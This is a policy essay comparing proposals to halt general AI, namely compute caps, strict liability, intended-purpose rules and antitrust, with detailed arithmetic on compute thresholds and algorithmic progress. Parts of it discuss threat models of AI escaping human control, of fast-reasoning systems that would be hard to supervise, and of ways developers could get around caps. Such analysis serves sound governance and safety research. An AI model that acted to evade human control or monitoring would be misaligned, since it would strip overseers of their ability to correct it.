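# Compute Caps, Strict Liability and Intended-Purpose Rules as Ways to Stop General AI

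## Two calls to stop general AI and the remedies each proposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is highly capable, works across most kinds of task and can act on its own. Several of the largest technology companies say they aim to build it. Two groups think they should not. Safety advocates fear that humans would lose control of such a system, or that it would cause a catastrophe. Ethics critics object to the pursuit itself, which they say already harms workers and the public, concentrates power in a few firms and produces systems that nobody can properly test.

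The two groups want different laws. Safety advocates mostly want limits on the computing power ("compute") used for AI, control of the specialised chips that supply it, and strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof that the developer was careless. Ethics critics mostly want systems with a stated purpose, documentation of training data, outside audits and antitrust action. People often confuse whether a measure is worth having with whether it would stop general AI, partly because some of these measures might be worth having even if they did nothing to stop it.

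### The safety advocates

The public dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the labs did not stop.

Two years later the institute's executive director, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, published a fuller programme. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should close the way to AGI and to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field. He proposes four measures:

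- standard measurement and reporting of the compute that developers use to train and run models;
- hard caps on that compute, which governments would enforce through law and through security features in the chips;
- strict liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable, with exemptions ("safe harbours") for more limited ones;
- safety and security requirements that rise with risk, so that developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee control before building them.

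Besides loss of control, Aguirre warns of concentration of power as a handful of companies absorb much of the economy, sudden automation of most desk work, wider access to weapons of mass destruction, and war between states that fear a rival's lead. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if engineers solved "alignment", the problem of getting AI to reliably do what people want. He therefore considers more alignment research insufficient and asks for a limit on what companies may build.

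Aguirre instead wants "Tool AI", meaning systems that may be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His examples include advanced coding assistants and research tools. The website for *Keep the Future Human* states that AI development itself should continue because of its benefits. Aguirre does not intend the prohibition to be permanent. He allows that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, provided the choice is deliberate and the science and institutions have caught up first.

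### The ethics critics

Three days after the pause letter appeared, four researchers whose work it had cited rejected it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the flood of synthetic media. They asked for a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and holding builders accountable for their products' outputs. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, similarly argued in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that talk of hypothetical risks draws attention away from enforcement that is needed at once.

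The critics' best-known attack on AGI as a goal is a paper that Timnit Gebru, who runs the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. As DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains, they trace the wish to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement through seven ideologies whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. This genealogy is contentious. It bears on the motives of some founders and funders, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share those beliefs. Their engineering complaint does not depend on the genealogy. According to the summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they hold that a system meant for everything is inherently unsafe because no one can design suitable tests for it, and they urge researchers and practitioners to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.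 Turning this professional advice into law takes further steps, which product-safety law has not always taken. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), by a group of international AI experts, pointed out that the European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act in effect excused the developers of general-purpose AI from its documentation duties.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower case. The paper, by sixteen researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. People use the same word for different things and so seem to agree when they don't. A vague goal encourages bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim that nobody has defined precisely. Choices about which abilities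 count as intelligence are treated as technical, though they are partly political. Money and luck determine which goals researchers pursue, and they chase top scores on popular tests because those are rewarded, though the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use. Affected communities, other disciplines and anyone without huge computing resources have little say. The remaining trap, "generality debt", is closest to the demand for a stated purpose. Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work grows harder, much as it does with hastily written software.

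They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and letting more people help choose them. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the term will be hyped however carefully anyone defines it.

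None of this is a ban, and persuading researchers probably would not stop a company. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that industry has a structural advantage in setting the field's goals because it owns the computers. A university department could adopt all three recommendations without limiting what the large labs train.

The AI Now Institute has gone furthest towards actual legislation. In AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it wrote with the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and EPIC, most of the critics' remedies appear together, with reasons:

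- On purpose, the three groups would prohibit most secondary uses of personal data, and would let firms process sensitive data only where a product that the person asked for strictly requires it. They give privacy as a reason, and also competition, since they think the largest firms owe their dominance mainly to the data they hold.
- On documentation, they would have companies record foreseeable harms and their plans to reduce them, show that a system works as advertised, and publish a version in a federal database. They want to shift the burden of proof away from the injured and from under-resourced regulators.
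- On audits, they ask for yearly assessments by independent auditors with full access. They are also suspicious of audits, and reject regimes that rely mainly on them, especially where the company audits itself or pays a contractor to do it.
- On antitrust, they would forbid the dominant cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) to own large-scale commercial AI. They argue that the double role is anticompetitive and drives a race in which each firm rushes out unsafe products.

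The critics designed nearly all of these measures to reduce harms that people suffer now, and mostly did not propose judging them by whether they would prevent AGI. For example, a data rule succeeds if it protects patients' records, whatever AI systems laboratories go on to train.

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's survey of the industry, is a partial exception because it rejects large-scale AI as a direction. It calls for breaking up the big companies and for innovation without AI at its centre. In April 2026 the AI Now Institute added a toolkit for states and localities that want to stop the spread of data centres. The report's objection is to power, and it argues that this objection holds whether or not the technology works well. That matters because some of the institute's other arguments have aged badly. In June 2025 the institute relied on a survey of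 nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a case based on their weakness would now be hard to defend.

Safety advocates and critics agree on more than their exchanges suggest, since both blame a commercial race and fear concentrated power. But they disagree on at least one point of policy. The AI Now Institute counts increasingly aggressive export controls among the bad effects of talk about existential risk, while Aguirre's enforcement plan depends on the chip supply chain. The mistrust has also lasted, and in November 2026 the institute was still separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

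### How developers make a general model

Each remedy applies at some point in the making of a model, so it helps to know the steps.

The developer of a leading general model starts with terabytes of data. According to Aguirre, this includes a large fraction of all the good-quality text that people have ever written, along with images, sound and video. The developer also needs a great many specialised chips running together in data centres. Only a handful of companies make these chips, and a few cloud companies own much of the computing capacity.

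The next step is to train the model, a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to what follows, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Predicting text well takes many different skills, so the network develops abilities that no one specified, including many in GPT-4 that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that complete a task correctly. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took a total of about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

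Developers turn a trained network into a product by connecting it to tools such as web search and adding "scaffolding", ordinary software that passes the output of one model to another or back to the same one for checking. They can also let the model reason at length before it answers, which takes compute every time someone uses it. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on each puzzle in one test. At the higher figure, two thousand puzzles would take as much computation as he estimates for all of GPT-4's training.

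Much of a system's autonomy comes from this later work, and it can arrive suddenly, because a small gain in reliability can turn an assistant that needs watching into one that works alone. If a task has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it completes the task about half the time (0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54). At 99.9 percent per step, it can complete a task of nearly 700 steps about half the time.

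The company then decides whether to keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights, which it cannot take back. After release, customers use the model and other firms build it into their products, and harm may result.

| Stage | Remedies that apply there | Who asks for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Disclosure of training data; limits on reuse of personal data | Gebru and colleagues; AI Now Institute |
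| Chips and data centres | Tracking of compute | Aguirre |
| Chips and data centres | Separation of cloud companies from AI; limits on construction | AI Now Institute; AI Now Institute |
| Training | Compute caps; guarantees of control before development | Aguirre |
| Release | Proof that a system is not harmful and works as advertised | AI Now Institute |
| Use | Strict liability; compute caps on running models | Aguirre |
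| Use | Yearly independent audits; bans on particular uses | AI Now Institute |

### What "preventing AGI" could mean in late 2026

The term "AGI" has never had a settled meaning. According to the AI Now Institute, it dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. (Aguirre gives the figure as revenue.) Under such a test, whether AGI existed could depend on prices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define the term, and list eight things that researchers mean by "generality" alone, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance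 surprises people.

Aguirre distinguishes three levels of AGI, which is more useful for policy. "Weak" AGI performs a range of tasks about as well as an average person. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, on its own, and learns new skills efficiently. In March 2025 he classed the chatbots of the time as weak AGI, thought that o3 with tools and scaffolding might have reached partial AGI in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, and classed no system as full AGI. General models now carry out long tasks unaided, so partial AGI is no longer speculative. How close they are to full AGI depends on how strictly one reads "roughly all".

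A call to prevent AGI can therefore mean at least three things today. It may mean halting further advances while leaving existing models in place. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a statement of this type in October, whose signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely.

Or it may mean no autonomous version, so companies could still sell general models, but only as assistants under human direction. This is close to Aguirre's Tool AI. It is awkward to enforce because, as Aguirre notes, developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it. An inspector who looked only at the model's weights could miss the change.

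The most drastic reading of "stopping general AI" is withdrawing systems that already exist. Safety advocates seldom ask for this, and a cap on new training runs would not achieve it, but some of the critics' tools might. US regulators have already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, a remedy the AI Now Institute singles out for praise. A strict rule against systems without a defined purpose would apply to general models already on sale as well as to new ones. These remedies may therefore be the most effective against existing systems, even though they look weakest against future ones.

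### Four questions to ask of any remedy

Since "prevent" is so slippery, it is better to put the same questions to each measure than to ask in general whether it works.

1. Does it forbid, or does it only set a price or require disclosure? A compute cap forbids. Liability sets a price, which a rich enough developer may decide to pay. A duty to publish a description of the training data leaves the developer free to train.
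2. Does it apply before a system exists, or only when someone sells or uses it? Drug approval, the AI Now Institute's favoured comparison, keeps an unsafe medicine off the market, but by then the compound is already in the laboratory. With AGI, the laboratory is where safety advocates expect part of the danger to be.
3. Which developers does it reach? A rule for products may miss a company that uses a model only internally. A national law may miss a foreign laboratory, and most laws make room for the military.
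4. How long does it keep working? Better data and algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that binds this year may bind nobody later on. Court cases and break-ups take years to begin with.

The signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked every laboratory for a complete stop before the next systems existed, with a government moratorium if the companies refused. On paper, that is about as strong as a proposal can be on the first three questions. But Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had rejected the letter, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A ban needs a threshold that an inspector can measure, and the letter had none. Its minimum term was also only six months. Compute caps are an attempt to fix both faults by replacing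 "more powerful" with a number of operations and the six months with a limit that has no end date.

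## How a cap on training compute works and how long it holds

To apply a cap, a regulator needs a figure that a developer can work out before training begins. For language models there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token the computer multiplies a number by every weight and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. So a model with 2 trillion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens needs roughly 6 × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, just under 10<sup>27</sup>. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, in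 which case only that fraction counts.)

Companies often don't disclose how much compute they use for training, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, the length of the training run and the share of full speed that the chips achieve. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and would perform 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> in three months at 40 percent of that speed. They would perform about half as many with more precise 16-bit numbers, so a law would have to specify whether 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally.

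Outside estimates of training compute can be very rough. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates in *Models over 1e25 FLOP* that training Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, took 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it inferred that figure from the model's test scores. Estimates made this way are unsuitable for a cap, whose main attraction is that nobody has to judge how capable a model is. Aguirre would require developers to report their own compute totals, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output.

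### What counts towards the total

A developer could get round a naive count of training compute by splitting the work. In "distillation", for instance, a large "teacher" model produces the examples from which a small one learns, and people usually count only the small one's training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

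Aguirre tries to close this gap by counting every computation that could have changed the final result, however far back it lies. In practice his rule works out as follows:

- A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that someone has trained further, carries the original model's whole total plus the cost of the extra training and of preparing its data.
- A distilled model carries its own training and its teacher's. DistilBERT would count as 103 percent of its teacher, not 3 percent.
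- Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model wrote, brings that model's compute along with it, and so on back through earlier models.
- Trial models that people look at and throw away do not count.

The chain stops wherever a human has made a "significant change" to the input, but Aguirre does not define "significant". The web now holds large amounts of machine-written text, and on a strict reading anyone who trains on it would have to add the compute of the models that wrote it. On a loose reading, a company could pay people to edit synthetic data lightly and restart the count from zero. The exemption for discarded trials also lets a laboratory make many attempts just below the cap and keep the best.

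Aguirre's second limit is on speed. He would forbid running any AI system at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, because a system that reasons hundreds of times faster than people would be hard to supervise even if its reasoning were ordinary. By his conversion, this is about 100,000 H100 chips working on one system. The largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or fifteen times the limit. Its owner could still use all of it to serve separate customers, since copies of a model that don't affect one another's answers would presumably count separately. An inspector would have to check whether the copies were passing work to each other, because then they would count together.

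In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that sets out the plan, Aguirre applies the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP cap to all the computation that goes into an output, including what the model does while answering. A model that took 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would have 10<sup>26</sup> left for any one answer. At the maximum permitted speed, it could run for about eleven and a half days before reaching the cap.

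### The proposed caps and the models above them

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would send all the most advanced development through a single international body. Aguirre endorses this plan too, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would temporarily halt training above a threshold.

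*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed and the strictest proposal. Its four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup>. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian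 abuse.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, set the four proposals side by side:

| Plan | Ban on training above | Ban on running above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s |
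| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training | none given | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or 16 H100 chips |

"Post-training" is any training a developer adds after the model has learned to predict text. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists the 10<sup>25</sup> figure as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

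The caps range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed with 16-bit numbers would take about a month to reach the lowest cap and about eighty years to reach the highest.

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. This is half of the highest caps, 50 times the cap of Al Ramiah and colleagues and 500 times that of Scher and colleagues. Newer models are probably larger. The LessWrong estimate is about 10<sup>27</sup> for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud, though the true figure may be a little higher. It rests on guesses about chips and running time, so nobody outside the companies can say for certain whether a model has exceeded Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup>. No model had come near that cap when he proposed it in March 2025, but by Epoch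 AI's figures the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would be past 10<sup>27</sup> by now.

The strictest cap would ban even models trained with far less compute than the leading companies' largest ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B. Their proposed treaty would prohibit anyone from training either model again.

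People could still use both, however. Scher and colleagues want to restrict new training while keeping current applications available. They limit post-training separately because a developer could otherwise keep improving a large model trained before the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues also aim their pause at training. Aguirre is stricter about models above his caps. Under his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop new runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but his risk tiers also prohibit deploying any model above either cap until an international agreement lifts it. If Mythos was trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, Anthropic would have to withdraw it.

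### How long a cap delays a capability

A cap limits computation, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Suppose that some capability needs *R* FLOP of training today and that better methods divide the requirement by *k* every year. After *t* years the requirement is *R*/*k*<sup>*t*</sup>. A cap *C* stops blocking the capability when the requirement has fallen to *C*, which happens after

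*t* = log(*R*/*C*) / log(*k*) years.

If AGI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods, the caps hold for these lengths of time:

| Yearly fall in the requirement (*k*) | Cap of 10<sup>27</sup> | Cap of 10<sup>25</sup> | Cap of 10<sup>24</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
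| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

The figure of 10<sup>28</sup> is illustrative. Each extra factor of ten in *R* makes the cap hold for another 2.1 years if *k* is 3, or another year if *k* is 10. If the true requirement is already below the cap, the cap causes no delay.

The table also somewhat overstates the delay from the caps, since it assumes that a developer could use 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP today. If the largest runs now use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and would grow fivefold a year without a cap, developers would need about ten months to reach AGI anyway with *k* at 3, and about seven with *k* at 10. Subtracting this time from the table's figures gives the delay that the law itself causes. The 10<sup>27</sup> cap adds about fifteen months with *k* at 3 and only about five with *k* at 10. The 10<sup>24</sup> cap still adds about seven and a half years with *k* at 3 and about three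 and a half with *k* at 10.

### How fast the requirement falls

How long a cap holds depends on *k*, which researchers don't know well. The usual way to measure it is to pick a level of ability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first combines many tests into one scale of ability. Within each narrow band of the scale, it then looks for models that used less compute than any earlier model in that band, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. Another approach is to write an equation that relates compute, ability and time, and fit it to all the models at once.

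Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. The best-known study, from 2024, found a threefold fall each year for language models from 2012 to 2023. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's main method gives sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and found 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the trend lines, and forecast about 20-fold for the following year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree on roughly three- to fourfold, though one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two- to sixfold.

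In the most careful recent review of the evidence, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He acknowledges that the data are poor. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well on tests with a fifth of the training compute, which taken literally would mean a fall of more than 200 million-fold a year. Another researcher's criticism implies that one of Ho's earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high. Later work has not narrowed the range much, and in August 2026 *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still gave it as 3 to 60. Tenfold seems a sensible middle figure for planning a cap, with threefold as the hopeful case.

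These numbers are about training, and people easily confuse them with the price of using AI, which tends to fall faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold yearly fall, but attributed it partly to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Without those, it put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. Developers can also make a model cheap to run by training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute gives roughly a tenfold saving each time someone uses the model. The price of an ability can therefore fall while the compute needed to train for it rises, so the 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the formula above.

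More hopefully for supporters of caps, a cap might itself slow *k* down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained small models with older and newer methods. With 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and with thirty times more compute it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend is extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the total gain from the older design to a modern Transformer would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of data, and both help more as models get larger.

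If that is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growth in compute and would stop under a cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* repeats the calculation for 2012 to 2023 and finds that only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9 percent a year, did not depend on scale. At that rate, a 10<sup>27</sup> cap would delay a capability that requires 10<sup>28</sup> by about 25 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it, so ability stops rising once compute stops growing.

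I would not base a law on this, because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the conclusion extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond them. The experiments also did not test better data, which Ho credits with much of the recent progress. He points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work better at scale because compute was growing. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that don't depend on scale.

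Two parts of the argument do seem solid. First, many of the fastest estimates of *k* include small models that learned from larger ones. If nobody may train the larger models, small models can learn only from those that already exist. Second, major advances appear to require large tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, found that the most important past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and prove. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> leaves plenty of room for such tests, but a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> leaves much less, so a low cap probably gains time in both ways.

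### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Training compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it was a few years ago. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which think at length before they answer. They depend on reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task.

The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen about 14 points a year since. The growth of training compute did not jump to match. On some science and mathematics tests, Ho and a colleague found that early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute.

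GPT-5 shows that a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. It did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-4.5, the bigger model, had already disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

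Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the simple formula leaves out the compute the model uses to write out its attempts, which is about two more operations per parameter for each token. The total is therefore roughly 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. With the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues allow for post-training, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could practise on about 125 billion tokens. That would limit a large company, though it is generous for a university. The same Epoch AI article predicted that OpenAI would increase its total training compute again with GPT-6. If companies scale up the new methods in this way, a cap would limit them.

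The compute a model uses to answer is harder to deal with, since three of the four plans do not count it towards a total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI systems use about four times as much compute in running as in training, and expects running's share to rise. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get more from a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer or sampling many answers and choosing among them, and notes that these sometimes use as much compute as a small training run. It also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but training compute still explains a lot, and Epoch AI continues to describe the history of AI progress as dominated by scale.

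Aguirre's plan handles this best because it counts the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, but its limit is huge. He thought OpenAI's o3 might use 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on a single hard puzzle, which is one hundred-thousandth of that limit. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, argues that a model that becomes dangerous only after a vast amount of reasoning would need a vast number of chips, which would already be in data centres under inspection. This holds only if the model does need that much reasoning. According to the same paper, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips.

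### A first filter or a final limit

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), gives the standard defence of compute thresholds. Training compute roughly tracks capability and risk, developers can estimate it before they begin, outsiders can check it, and it costs little to measure. The paper concludes that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, with extra duties for general models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

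Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published the best-known criticism in the same year. She argues that thresholds fixed in law are short-sighted because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Later events, such as the rise of reasoning models soon after she wrote, have mostly supported her on the facts. The 2026 paper adds that fine-tuning usually needs less than 1 percent of the original training compute and can still change what a model can do. Even so, *Beyond Training* finds that the literature has settled close to Heim and Koessler's position that training compute is useful for an initial screen but inadequate alone.

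That supports a cap less than it may seem, because a cap needs a much closer link between compute and danger than a filter does. A filter's mistakes matter less because a second test follows. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms, and if it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with other powers may still notice. A cap has no second test, so it permanently stops harmless large models and lets dangerous small ones through.

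Al Ramiah and colleagues know that compute is only loosely linked to dangerous abilities, but they think limiting it is better than the obvious alternative, which is to test models for those abilities and forbid the ones that fail. Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and they can only test a model after somebody has built it. A limit on compute applies before either problem arises.

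### Lowering the cap

If the requirement falls every year, the law can lower the cap every year. All the plans allow for some adjustment. Aguirre would let an international agency reduce the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts, and a way for it to choose the number. Whenever a model reaches a known level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any before it, the panel would reduce the cap to match. They would add a wide safety margin, since the tests are imprecise. (A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would skip the proxy and let the government limit the growth of capability directly.)

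Such a panel would always work from old data. Suppose it assumes that *k* is 3 and divides the cap by three each year, while the true figure is 10. After three years the cap is about 37 times too high. A binding cap would also leave the panel with fewer new models to take measurements from.

A cap also cannot usefully be set below the amount of compute people can get from unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. A capability that needs 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP today would come within their reach in about ten years if *k* is 3, and in under five if it is 10. Aguirre would require stricter verification only for clusters of about a thousand H100s or more. A cluster just below that size can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, which shortens those times to about six and three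 years. To make the cap last longer, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. According to Barnett, governing AI through compute would probably be impossible if one ordinary graphics card could train a dangerous model.

### Restricting research

The other response is to slow *k*. Scher and colleagues would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training a large model across many small, scattered clusters. They say the ban would cover only a narrow range of machine learning work, though it might expand. States would check on one another by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring where specialists work.

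Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. By the formula, cutting *k* from 10 to 3 makes any cap last about twice as long. *k* would have to stay at about 1.36 for the 10<sup>24</sup> cap to keep a 10<sup>28</sup> capability out of reach for thirty years, and at about 1.26 for the 10<sup>27</sup> cap to do so for even ten years. Both values are far below any measured rate for language models, except the rate for the small part of past progress that did not depend on scale.

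A treaty restricting AI research would probably be hard to enforce. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres are unlikely to open their classified research either, and even an honest state would struggle to prove that it had no secret programme. Secret programmes might still be noticed, because few people can currently advance the leading models and a government that recruited them might find their absence hard to explain.

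The ban would also have to cover work on data if Ho is correct that better data account for much of the recent gain. Companies now spend billions on training data and on practice problems for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Much of this work looks like writing good exam questions. Forbidding it as research would be odd, and the work would be hard to distinguish from preparing a permitted, specialised system.

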